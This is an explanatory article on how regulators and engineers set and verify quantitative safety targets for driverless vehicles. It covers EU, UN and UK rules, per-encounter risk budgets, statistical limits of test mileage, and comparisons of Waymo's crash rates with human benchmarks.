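The approval authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, including one with a pedestrian dummy that crosses at 5 km/h. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road shape, so the manufacturer cannot prepare for only one version of each test. Simulation can support these tests but not replace them.

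A vehicle could pass many collision tests by braking at every possible hazard. The authority therefore also places harmless objects in the lane, such as a manhole lid or a small branch, and the vehicle fails if it responds with emergency braking harder than 5 m/s². The tests must also show that it does not disrupt traffic by stopping too often. In reinforcement learning, the reward for progress discourages the same overcautious driving.

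Under Annex II, if some risk to life is unavoidable, the system may not weigh people by their personal characteristics, and it may not put its occupants' lives above those of people outside the vehicle. A training objective that penalizes a passenger's death more than a pedestrian's would appear to conflict with the second prohibition, even if the resulting policy killed very few people.

The rules in Annex III are more binding than the footnote, but a manufacturer may deviate from their parameters. If it does, it must document its own assumptions, support them with data from vehicles in service and demonstrate that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. A manufacturer can therefore use an argument about overall risk to justify changing the rule for a single encounter.

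### Rules for specified encounters and a rate for the rest

Ciuffo and colleagues distinguish between requirements that a manufacturer can verify directly, such as the general duties and the rules for specified encounters, and the risk that remains when the vehicle meets them, which they call the residual risk. A vehicle that meets the requirements can still crash because a collision was unavoidable or because nobody wrote a requirement for the conditions it faced. The manufacturer compares the residual risk with its acceptance criterion, which could be 10^-7 deaths per hour.

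Suppose that once every 10,000 hours another vehicle cuts in too close for the formula to apply, that the driverless vehicle hits it every time, and that one in a thousand of these collisions kills someone. The death rate would be 10^-4 × 10^-3, or 10^-7 per hour. The driverless vehicle would reach the indicative figure without ever breaking the cut-in rule. A vehicle with a far lower death rate could still fail approval for hitting one slow-moving pedestrian dummy in plain view.

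The manufacturer must show that the vehicle does not increase risk, either overall or in any of the safety-relevant scenarios. The scenario requirement would help prevent the shift in deaths towards pedestrians that Koopman and Widen imagined. How much it helps depends on how the manufacturer defines the scenarios. If "road user crosses ahead" is a single scenario, a fall in collisions with cyclists could hide a rise in collisions with pedestrians.

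Ciuffo and colleagues expect the manufacturer to combine the residual risks of all the scenarios into one global figure, but they warn that simply adding them can lead to wrong conclusions. They argue that a valid method has to take into account that the remaining failures mostly occur in rare and unusual conditions.

Adding the estimates gives the correct total if the scenarios do not overlap and each estimate is right, since expected numbers of deaths add up even when the events are related. Neither condition is likely to hold. Suppose a manufacturer lists 50 scenarios at 10^-9 deaths per hour each, for a total of 5 × 10^-8, or half the indicative figure. That total would be too high if a crash in which low sun hides a pedestrian on a wet road were counted in three of the scenarios, and too low if the manufacturer had missed a scenario. Ciuffo and colleagues recommend combining the numbers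 with qualitative arguments about why the vehicle is safe.

Reporting requirements for vehicles in service also cover both individual events and rates. The manufacturer must notify the authorities without delay of any collision in which someone needs medical assistance, an airbag deploys or the damage exceeds a threshold. Every year it must report aggregated data per hour or per kilometre, and show that the vehicles' safety is consistent with what the authority assessed before approval.

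### The 2026 amendment on automated parking

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the regulation in March 2026, mainly for automated valet parking, but left paragraph 7 of Annex II and the footnote unchanged.

Since 2022, EU law had limited each type of driverless vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year. If 1,500 vehicles each drove for 10 hours a day, they would drive 5.5 million hours a year and cause about 0.55 deaths at the indicative rate, so an authority could hardly check that rate against their record. The Commission concluded that parking systems were ready for large-scale production, and the amendment contains the extra requirements the Commission considered necessary before allowing them in unlimited numbers.

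The new Annex V limits a car to 30 km/h while it is parking itself. It also replaces the cut-in formula and the rules on crossing pedestrians with a much stricter duty to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross the car's path or are already in front of it. It sets no threshold for excusing a collision when time is short.

Given the braking values in the cut-in rule for belted passengers, a car at 30 km/h needs about 8 metres to stop. To stop in time for someone stepping out from behind a pillar 3 metres ahead, it could be going no faster than about 17 km/h. The duty to avoid all collisions therefore also limits speed wherever something blocks the view. In a car park, this delays any passenger by only a few seconds. On a street lined with parked cars, it would slow traffic considerably, which may be why the ordinary rule for hidden pedestrians only requires the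 car to reduce its impact speed.

The manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object" for the tests of this duty, which is the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. If it specified a ten-year-old, the standard tests would not show whether the car stops for a toddler, although the duty would still apply. The authority can require additional tests and sets the criteria for passing them.

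### The United Nations regulation

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts a forum that writes vehicle rules for countries well beyond Europe. In June 2026, the forum approved two regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, a UN Regulation under a 1958 treaty and a parallel Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 treaty. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for such systems.

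As of early October 2026, the UN Regulation is not in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 treaty of the draft, provisionally numbered 185. They have six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than one-fifth do, so it could enter into force at the end of January 2027. It would not bind members that object or give notice that they do not intend to apply it from that date.

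The UN rules require the manufacturer to demonstrate that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). They cover more vehicles than the EU regulation, including cars that drive themselves on a motorway but require the driver to take over elsewhere. The manufacturer makes its argument in a safety case, a structured document that connects safety claims to evidence. The drafting group's Japanese co-chair explained when presenting the drafts in March 2026 that they rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, as UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records.

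"At least as safe as a competent and careful driver" could mean a lower crash rate over millions of hours, or behaviour as good as such a driver's in each encounter. UNECE's draft *ADS guidance and interpretation document* does not presume that any single approach is better, but the manufacturer has to explain how it determines and applies the comparison. Of the two systems invented at the start, System A creeps across in front of pedestrians but rarely hits one, so it might do well in a comparison of crash rates. System B nearly always gives way but hits more people, so it might do well in a comparison of behaviour at crossings.

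The drafters also have not settled whether animals count as road users. In May 2026 an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed adding them to the definition of "other road user". Some experts questioned whether vehicles would then have to respond to animals such as insects, and the group agreed to discuss the proposal again in July. The draft already lists animal behaviours that a vehicle may encounter, in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists.

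### The British Automated Vehicles Act

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar driver standard. Before authorising a vehicle as self-driving, the government must be satisfied that it can travel safely and legally without a human controlling or monitoring it. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, which is roughly anything that would have been a driving offence if a human had been driving. The Act therefore tolerates some risk of violations, as a budget does.

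The Act requires the Secretary of State to issue a Statement of Safety Principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use should make roads in Great Britain safer than they would otherwise be. The second aim also depends on the total distance driven. If robotaxis were exactly as safe per kilometre as careful drivers but drew many passengers from trains, they could satisfy the first aim while increasing the number of road deaths.

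The Act provides for investigating individual infractions as well as monitoring general performance after authorisation. An investigator can look into a single car that ran a red light, without waiting for enough driving to estimate a rate. The company behind the driving system is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and sanctions include fines and loss of authorisation.

A single infraction does not prove that the risk was unacceptably high, however. Suppose 1,000 cars each encounter 100 red lights a day and have a 1 in 10 million chance of running each one. The fleet would still run between three and four red lights a year on average. The investigator would have to decide whether each infraction reveals a fault the company should correct or is part of the risk the government accepted when it authorised the vehicle.

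The principles are meant to help with such decisions, but the Act leaves their content to the government. The Department for Transport opened a call for evidence on them in June 2025. At the time, it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. Until a statement of the principles takes effect, manufacturers have no official principles for judging how safe is "acceptably safe" or how low a risk of infractions is "acceptably low".

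## Turning a yearly accident budget into a limit for each encounter

Researchers in Sweden, several of them at the driving-software companies Zenuity and Zenseact, have developed a way to turn a limit on deaths per hour into a limit on how fast a car may drive in a particular situation, such as passing a row of parked vans. They first limit how often accidents of each severity may happen. From this limit and how often pedestrians appear on a road, they calculate the highest acceptable chance of hitting each pedestrian. The car then has to drive slowly enough that braking can keep the chance of a collision within that limit.

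### A limit for each severity

Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, proposed the first step as a replacement for part of ISO 26262. Under that standard, engineers list the situations in which a malfunction could cause harm and estimate how often a car is in each one. Warg and colleagues object that the list would be practically endless for a self-driving car, and that the frequencies depend on the car's own decisions. For example, if a fault limits a car's braking to 4 m/s², a human driver who expects stronger braking might hit someone. An automated car that can measure its own braking could slow down and leave larger gaps, so it would rarely need to brake harder than that.

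A quantitative risk norm starts from outcomes instead. It divides them into classes, such as light injuries, severe injuries and deaths, and sets a maximum frequency for each. The classes can also include frightening events without injury, such as passing within a metre of a pedestrian at more than 10 km/h. Engineers then sort every conceivable incident into types and give each type a limit. For each class, the contributions from all the types must total less than the maximum.

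In one of the paper's invented examples, 70% of collisions with pedestrians or cyclists below 10 km/h cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate injuries. If such collisions happened 10 times per million hours, 7 would count towards the limit on light injuries and 3 towards the limit on moderate ones. If moderate injuries were over their limit, engineers would have to make these collisions, or another type that causes moderate injuries, less frequent.

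Warg and colleagues point out that a car could meet a low limit on deaths even if all the dead were children, because children turned out to be harder to avoid than adults. They consider this hardly acceptable, so dividing the budget requires ethical decisions as well as arithmetic. They also acknowledge that stating how many people a car may kill or injure per hour may seem controversial, but they answer that current standards already allow some such number without stating it.

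### From hours to encounters

Warg and colleagues do not specify the limits. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, by Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, gives an example for pedestrians, with impact speed as the measure of severity. The norm is a minimum mean time between impacts, which would be based on Swedish injury data and an estimate of the hours people drive. It ranges from 100,000 hours for impacts below 10 km/h to a billion hours for impacts above 40 km/h. A fleet that drives 100 million hours a year could therefore average 1,000 of the mildest impacts a year, but only one of the most severe every ten years.

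The second input is exposure, here the mean time between pedestrians appearing on the road. Krook and colleagues assume 1,000 hours for urban roads with a speed of 50 km/h and 10 million hours for highways with a speed of 100 km/h. The limit for each encounter is then

allowed chance of impact = mean time between pedestrians / minimum mean time between impacts

On the urban road, a car meets 100 pedestrians in 100,000 hours, and the budget allows it to hit one of them at less than 10 km/h, so the allowed chance of such a collision is 1% per encounter. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's two tables.

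| Impact speed | Minimum mean time between impacts | Allowed chance per encounter, urban road | Allowed chance per encounter, highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 km/h | 100,000 hours | 1% | No limit |
| 10–20 km/h | 1 million hours | 0.1% | No limit |
| 20–30 km/h | 10 million hours | 0.01% | No limit |
| 30–40 km/h | 100 million hours | 0.001% | 10% |
| Above 40 km/h | 1 billion hours | 0.0001% | 1% |

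The conversion makes the budget easier to use in simulation and training. A simulator can start every run with a pedestrian stepping into the road, so the developer doesn't have to simulate 1,000 uneventful hours for each encounter. Confirming a one-in-a-million chance of an accident per encounter would still take millions of runs.

The car also has to meet the whole norm on each road separately. It cannot make up for too many impacts in the city by spending more hours on highways, as it could if the norm applied only to its average over all roads.

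### Choosing a speed that the brakes can support

Precautionary Safety, which Rodrigues de Campos, Kianfar and Brännström introduced in 2021, uses the norm to set the car's speed. As Krook and colleagues describe the method, the developer simulates how an existing collision-avoidance system brakes for a pedestrian from different starting speeds. For each starting speed, this gives the chance of each impact speed. Dividing the exposure by this chance gives the mean time between such impacts. If that time is shorter than the norm allows, the car may not drive at that starting speed on that road.

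On an urban road with a speed of 70 km/h, for example, a pedestrian appears once in 10,000 hours. If the car drives at 60 km/h, it has a 5% chance of hitting the pedestrian at 10–20 km/h:

10,000 / 0.05 = 200,000 hours between impacts

The norm requires a million hours, so 60 km/h is too fast.

The car has to meet the norm for all five ranges of impact speed. Suppose slowing to 50 km/h reduces the chance of an impact at 10–20 km/h to 0.8%, which is below this road's limit of 1%. If the chance of an impact at 30–40 km/h is still 0.02%, above the limit of 0.01%, the car has to slow down further. Better sensors or brakes would let it drive faster.

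*A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, 2026) extends the method beyond speed to other driving decisions. Its constraints depend on the car's abilities, the external conditions, the likely behaviour of other road users and how far an event can be controlled, and they can change during a trip. In the case study, braking hard for a jaywalking pedestrian may save the pedestrian but cause the vehicle behind to hit the car, so a car that limited only pedestrian injuries could be less safe than it appeared. In the simulations, setting limits for several levels of injury was safer.

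The method needs data on how well the car performs in each situation. A thesis from KTH in Stockholm, *Efficient strategies for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, proposes that when data are limited, the car should make only decisions known to meet the norm. If there were little data for a road, the car would presumably have to drive more slowly there or avoid it.

Krook and colleagues work in the opposite direction, from a desired speed to what each part of the car must achieve. They first leave out probabilities and look for a proof that the car never hits a pedestrian if certain assumptions hold. The assumptions are that pedestrians move no faster than a stated speed, the sensors locate them within a stated error, and the brakes deliver roughly what the software requests. If these assumptions fail in no more than 1% of encounters, the car hits a pedestrian in no more than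 1% of them. Engineers can divide this 1% among perception, planning and braking, much as they divide a failure rate in a fault tree.

This combines a "never" rule with a budget for the cases in which the rule's assumptions fail. But the proof does not cover what happens in those cases. If the sensors miss a pedestrian completely, the car may hit them at full speed. The assumptions might have to hold in all but one in a million encounters to meet the limit on the worst impacts on the 50 km/h urban road, unless the developer could show that most failures lead to milder impacts. Krook and colleagues also give no evidence for their assumption about pedestrians' speed, and acknowledge that someone would have to validate it for the roads in question.

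### The pedestrian on the highway

The highway limits in the table are uncomfortably loose. The norm allows the car to hit one in 100 pedestrians at more than 40 km/h, compared with one in a million on the urban road, so the allowed chance of such an impact in each encounter is 10,000 times higher on the highway. For impacts below 10 km/h, the budget allows 10,000,000 / 100,000, or 100, impacts in 10 million hours, but only one pedestrian appears in that time. The allowed chance per encounter is therefore 100, and because no probability can exceed one, the norm sets no limit on these impacts.

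A car could even hit every pedestrian it met on this highway and still comply, for example, if 89% of the impacts were below 30 km/h, 10% were at 30–40 km/h and 1% were above 40 km/h.

Over a billion hours, however, the highway car would meet only about 100 pedestrians, so it could hit at most that many. The urban car would meet a million, and the norm would let it hit about 11,000 of them, mostly at less than 10 km/h. The norm would allow each car one impact above 40 km/h. Giving each highway pedestrian the same protection as an urban one would mean allowing only one such impact in 10 trillion hours. To meet that limit, the car might have to drive very slowly on an almost empty highway, where it would meet a pedestrian once in more than 1,000 years of continuous driving, and slow traffic on a highway causes rear-end collisions. Human drivers also go faster where they don't expect people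 on the road.

Noah Goodall makes another argument for this approach, cited in *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024). He argues that considering risk always leads to a recommendation, while considering rules may only reveal that they conflict. For example, "keep up with traffic" and "always be able to stop for a pedestrian" conflict on a highway, but the risk norm at least gives the car a speed.

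The norm is a poor guide once the pedestrian is in view, because it no longer matters how rarely people walk on highways. If a developer programmed the car to brake only as hard as the norm required, the car could hit the pedestrian at 25 km/h even though it had room to stop, and the passengers' only benefit would be gentler braking.

Precautionary Safety avoids this problem if the collision-avoidance system brakes fully for every pedestrian and the norm only limits the car's speed beforehand. That is a sound use of a budget, since someone has to decide how much to slow down for people who will probably not appear. But only the design of the collision-avoidance system requires full braking, so a regulator who checked only the norm would not notice if that requirement were missing.

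One way to create this duty is to require that risk be as low as reasonably practicable, a principle that the University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* describes. A developer must show that the effort and expense of reducing the risk further would be disproportionate to the benefit. Braking fully for a visible pedestrian takes little of either, so a developer could hardly justify leaving it out, even where the norm sets no limit. Koopman and Widen likewise list avoiding negligent driving as a separate requirement from reducing overall risk.

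### Reserving part of the total for each hazard

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW used a similar method for a car on sale. The system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, and the driver can look away from the road but has to take over when asked. BMW sets its overall limit by taking injury rates for human drivers and reducing them by a safety factor. In one example, human driving causes 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths per billion hours, a combined rate of 1.5 × 10^-7 per hour. The paper simplifies its examples for clarity, so their numbers do not describe BMW's actual system.

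BMW's limit for each level of injury also covers anything worse, as Myers and Saigol's limits do, but the pedestrian norm's limit for each range of impact speed covers only that range. On the urban road in the table, a car with a 0.105% chance of an impact at 10–20 km/h and a 0.004% chance at 20–30 km/h would fail. It would pass if some of the milder impacts became more severe, changing the chances to 0.1% and 0.009%.

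For each hazard, BMW's engineers calculate

injuries per hour = situations per hour × chance of the wrong behaviour × chance of a collision × chance of injury

They provisionally reserve part of the overall limit for the hazard and work backwards to the highest acceptable chance of the wrong behaviour. Suppose that once in 50 hours the car ahead steers around a vehicle that is partly blocking the lane. If BMW's car doesn't react, it always collides, and one in ten collisions is fatal. With 10^-9 deaths per hour reserved for this hazard, the allowed chance of not reacting is

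10^-9 / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10^-7

or one in two million. No single sensor is likely to be that reliable, so the example design has separate radar, camera and lidar channels and brakes when any two of them request it.

Werling and colleagues do not require the car to react when a tree falls between it and the vehicle ahead. They estimate that this happens once in about 170 million hours and causes a severe injury one time in ten. Even if the car never reacts, the rate of severe injury is only 6 × 10^-10 per hour, or 0.4% of the human rate in the example, and they accept that risk. The reasoning is the same as for the highway pedestrian, except that the people at risk are in the car.

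For a third hazard, the calculation may give a limit that the sensors cannot meet. In the paper's example of automatic lane changes, the engineers recommend leaving the function out.

The reserved shares can change during development. If the blocked-lane hazard turns out to cause 2 × 10^-9 deaths per hour, the engineers can take another 10^-9 from a hazard that causes fewer than planned. They can only do this within limits, and in the paper's example, the first simulated death rate for the blocked lane exceeds the limit for the whole system, mainly because of the car's speed. A lower top speed would make the system unavailable too often, so the engineers limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in neighbouring lanes. This slows the car down in the conditions that make a blocked lane likely.

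### When the exposure estimate is wrong

Each encounter's limit is proportional to the estimated time between encounters. Suppose a developer assumes that a pedestrian appears on a highway once in 10 million hours, but one actually appears once in 100,000 hours. A car that performs exactly as designed in every encounter could then use its full 1% allowance and have an impact above 40 km/h once in 10 million hours, 100 times more often than the norm allows.

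The rarest encounters have the loosest limits, and their frequency is the hardest to estimate. If a developer's test cars drive 10 million highway hours without meeting any pedestrians, and encounters follow a Poisson distribution, the developer can be 95% confident only that the mean time between them is more than about 3.3 million hours. At that rate, the allowed chance of an impact above 40 km/h would be 0.33% instead of 1%.

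An average can also hide where the pedestrians are. Suppose that 90% of them are near broken-down vehicles, and that cars spend 0.1% of their highway hours passing such vehicles. A pedestrian then appears about once in 11,000 hours near a broken-down vehicle, and the allowed chance of an impact above 40 km/h falls from 1% to about 0.001%. The car would have to slow down there, as a careful driver does. On the rest of the highway, a pedestrian appears once in 100 million hours, so the allowed chance rises to 10%. The total number of permitted impacts stays the same, but nearly all of them now involve pedestrians away from broken-down vehicles, where they are least expected. A regulator could prevent this by letting developers use more detailed exposure data to tighten the limits but not to loosen them.

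The car's own decisions also affect exposure. Putze and colleagues raise this objection to an example in ISO 21448 that derives a tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour partly from a fixed probability of exposure. If a learned policy switched to a quicker route along a shopping street, the car would meet more pedestrians, and the old limit for each encounter would be too loose. A test that starts every run with a pedestrian already in the road would not reveal the increase in encounters.

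Warg and colleagues would let the car update its estimates while driving, using its sensors, roadside equipment and stored statistics for the place and time. The car could then slow down when a concert ends and crowds fill the street. Because an error in this information could make the car drive too fast, they require the information to be reliable enough for safety-critical decisions. *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* makes checking the models and assumptions behind Precautionary Safety a separate step in the argument that a car is safe.

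Automated cars may also change the conditions they drive in. If pedestrians learn that these cars always stop, more may step out in front of them. Werling and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the cars after they go on sale. In their example, a team working around the clock reviews every emergency stop across the fleet, and BMW can immediately switch the system off on a stretch of road with an unexpected cluster of stops. Such stops are presumably much more common than injuries, so the team may be able to act before anyone is hurt. It would be much harder to notice that pedestrians were appearing once in a million hours instead of once in 10 million, because even a large fleet would meet only a few of them in a year.

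## Proving a crash rate from test miles, fleet records and simulation

A manufacturer that accepts a limit of 10^-7 deaths per hour still has to show that its vehicles meet it. Putze and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 distinguishes the acceptance criterion, which is the limit itself, from the validation target, which is the value a manufacturer uses to argue that it has met the limit. The target could be a number of hours driven without a death. That number is easy to calculate, but it is usually more hours than a developer can drive before launch.

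### Three divided by the rate

If deaths occur independently at a constant rate r, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−rT). For 95% confidence, T has to be long enough that a fleet running exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of getting through it without a death:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05)/r, or about 3/r

For the EU's indicative figure of 10^-7 per hour, this is 30 million hours. The 3,000 cars in the earlier example drive 11 million hours a year, so they would need 2.7 years without a death. For the airliner figure of 10^-9 per hour, it is 3 billion hours, 20 times what the 2,000 aeroplanes in the earlier example would fly in 25 years.

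*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, does the same calculation in miles. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. The blog Driverless Future objected that the report should have counted fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people. By the blog's figures, counting crashes lowers the human rate by about 8% and raises the requirement to about 300 million miles.

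These are the shortest possible tests, because they assume that nobody dies. With deaths, the developer needs more driving to support the same claim.

| Deaths during the test | Exposure needed | At 10^-7 per hour | At 1.09 per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/r | 30 million hours | 275 million miles |
| 1 | 4.7/r | 47 million hours | 435 million miles |
| 2 | 6.3/r | 63 million hours | 578 million miles |
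| 3 | 7.8/r | 78 million hours | 711 million miles |

The developer has to choose a row before the test starts. A developer who extends the test after every death gets several chances to pass, which raises the risk of passing an unsafe fleet by luck above 5%.

A fleet that meets the limit can easily fail the shortest test. If its true rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of driving 3/r hours without a death. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is still only 74%. Showing a modest improvement on human drivers takes far longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement. The cars would kill about 43 people on average over that distance. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles and about 96 deaths.

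*Automated Driving System Safety* criticises RAND for using the Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. However, RAND's figure of 275 million miles does not depend on that distribution, and the distribution is a reasonable approximation when the expected number of deaths is 43 or 96.

### Why testing cannot show 10^-9 for software

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argued that no practical amount of testing could show that software fails as rarely as airliner rules require. It also considered whether a developer could avoid the long test by running several programs in parallel. Suppose each of two programs fails once in 30,000 hours, a rate a developer can test. If they fail independently, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But to confirm that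 they are independent enough, the developer would have to observe how often they fail together, which would again take billions of hours.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor updates an initial degree of belief as evidence arrives. An assessor who starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate and sees a system run for t hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running for another t hours. After 10,000 hours without a failure, the chance of one in the next hour is still about 1 in 10,000. To believe in a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour, the assessor needs either about a billion failure-free hours of operation or very strong grounds for confidence before the test. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that good development practice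 or experience with earlier products could provide those grounds.

The argument is less damaging for road vehicles, because the EU's figure is 100 times less strict than 10^-9 and a large fleet can drive 30 million hours within a few years. But regulators must first allow the fleet onto the road, so the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates.

### What survives a software update

The calculation is also valid only if the system doesn't change during the test. If the 3,000 cars receive new software every month, each version drives about 0.9 million hours. A month without a death then shows only that the version's rate is below about 3.3 × 10^-6 per hour, 33 times the EU's figure.

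Most updates leave most of the car's behaviour unchanged, so discarding all the miles driven before an update would be too strict. But counting all of them assumes that the update made nothing worse, and an update that improves lane changes could also make the car slower to recognise a cyclist.

Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor use earlier evidence without overstating it. The assessor states only a few beliefs that they can defend, then uses the least favourable of all the more detailed sets of beliefs consistent with them. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied it to driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*.

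Suppose that before any driving the assessor has confidence θ that the death rate is no higher than some value ε, which is below the limit r. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly ε if the assessor is right and barely above r if not. After T hours without a death, confidence that the car meets the limit is at least

θe^(−εT) / [θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−rT)]

If the limit is 10^-7 deaths per hour and an assessor is already 90% confident that the rate is at most 10^-8, reaching 95% confidence that the rate is within the limit takes 8.3 million hours without a death, instead of the 30 million required by the ordinary calculation. An assessor who starts at 50% needs about 33 million hours, more than the ordinary calculation requires. If the initial belief is only that the rate is no higher than the limit, so that ε equals r, confidence never rises above its starting level θ, however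 long the car drives. This is because, in the least favourable case, the true rate is almost the same whether the assessor is right or wrong, so the driving record can't be used to tell which is true.

After an update, the assessor can carry over confidence in the old version only with separate evidence that the new one is no worse. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that the old version met the limit, and simulations of past encounters give 90% confidence that the update did no harm. The chance that the new version exceeds the limit is then at most 15% (5% + 10%), so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that it meets the limit. Most of that 15% comes from the simulations rather than the fleet's record, and the method provides no way to check whether the 90% figure was sensible.

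### Waymo's record

Waymo has by far the largest published record of driving without a human driver. Waymo's *Safety Impact* reports 271.3 million such miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It takes crashes from federally required reports, regardless of fault, and compares them with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas.

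| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes, and number expected of human drivers | Reduction, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3, against 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80, against 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183, against 1,023 | 82% (79–85%) |

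The counts are calculated from Waymo's mileage and percentages. The intervals are calculated from those counts using the exact Poisson method that Waymo uses for its own crash rates, with the human benchmark treated as known. All three reductions are far too large to be due to chance. Even for the most serious outcome, three crashes are enough to show a reduction because human drivers would have had about 58.

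Estimates are less certain for categories with fewer crashes. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. For head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, Waymo had 9 and human drivers would have had 13, a difference that is not statistically significant. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), which covers the first 56.7 million miles, found 91% fewer intersection crashes with an airbag deployment, with an interval from 76% to 98%.

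The data do not yet show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people. Waymo's mileage almost equals RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths. Waymo includes deaths in the outcomes above but does not report them separately, because it considers the mileage too low for a statistical test.

A rough calculation supports Waymo's caution. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in four areas where Waymo operates, or 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, about six human-driven vehicles would be in fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo's count would have to be zero or one to show a lower rate with 95% confidence.

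The rate of 0.022 per million miles is twice RAND's 1.09 per 100 million miles, partly because it counts vehicles, so a fatal collision between two cars counts twice. For this reason, Waymo compares its crashed-vehicle rate with a human crashed-vehicle rate. Across the United States in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi company's crashed-vehicle rate with the 1.9 figure would make the company look almost twice as bad as it was.

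Waymo's figures also combine every version of its software. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives 170.7 million miles through December 2025, so Waymo drove roughly 100 million of the 271.3 million miles in the following six months. The record is good evidence about the service as a whole, but it would not quickly show whether the latest release was more dangerous. For each new release, Waymo relies on the approval criteria that Favarò and colleagues describe.

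### Criticism of the benchmark

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, checked Waymo's performance with a different method. Robotaxi companies have had to report even light scrapes, which human drivers often don't report. The researchers therefore read the narratives of 736 crashes from all companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They concluded that in 78% of the crashes, a reasonable person would not have called.

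One study found that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The ratio of the two rates was 0.32, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.40. For crashes with nonfatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). Waymo had no fatal crashes in that period, but a fleet with the human rate would have had only 1.1 on average and a 33% chance of having none.

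Both comparisons show a large reduction, but they use very different human benchmarks. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues at 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to have more crashes, and raises the human figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area and don't correct for unreported crashes, but they also leave out Waymo's minor crashes. Removing the correction from Waymo's overall benchmark would reduce the improvement in injury crashes from 82% to about 74%. The choice of area may have a larger effect, and it is harder to check.

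Teoh and colleagues caution that nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the crashes they compared, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much as injuries did. Teoh and colleagues also note that they relied on subjective judgements about short, partly redacted reports, and could study only Waymo because no other company publishes enough mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data but cannot show whether a company has fewer crashes overall.

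The human average also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider the average a legitimate baseline, but say that beating it does not make a car "safe". Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) goes further and calls "safer than humans" an unlivable standard. Nobody has good data on how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated directly. If their rate were half the average, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to 64% when compared with them.

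Data do exist for a stricter comparison, with drivers of newer cars. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the general population of drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of newer cars. Waymo collaborated on the study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, so the study is not fully independent.

In a 2025 post on *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Philip Koopman warns against comparing driving in low-risk conditions with averages that include high-risk ones. He also argues that overall rates can hide concentrations of risk and negligent driving. For example, Waymo's cars have illegally passed stopped school buses, and the table leaves out violations that injure nobody.

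### Making rare crashes common in simulation

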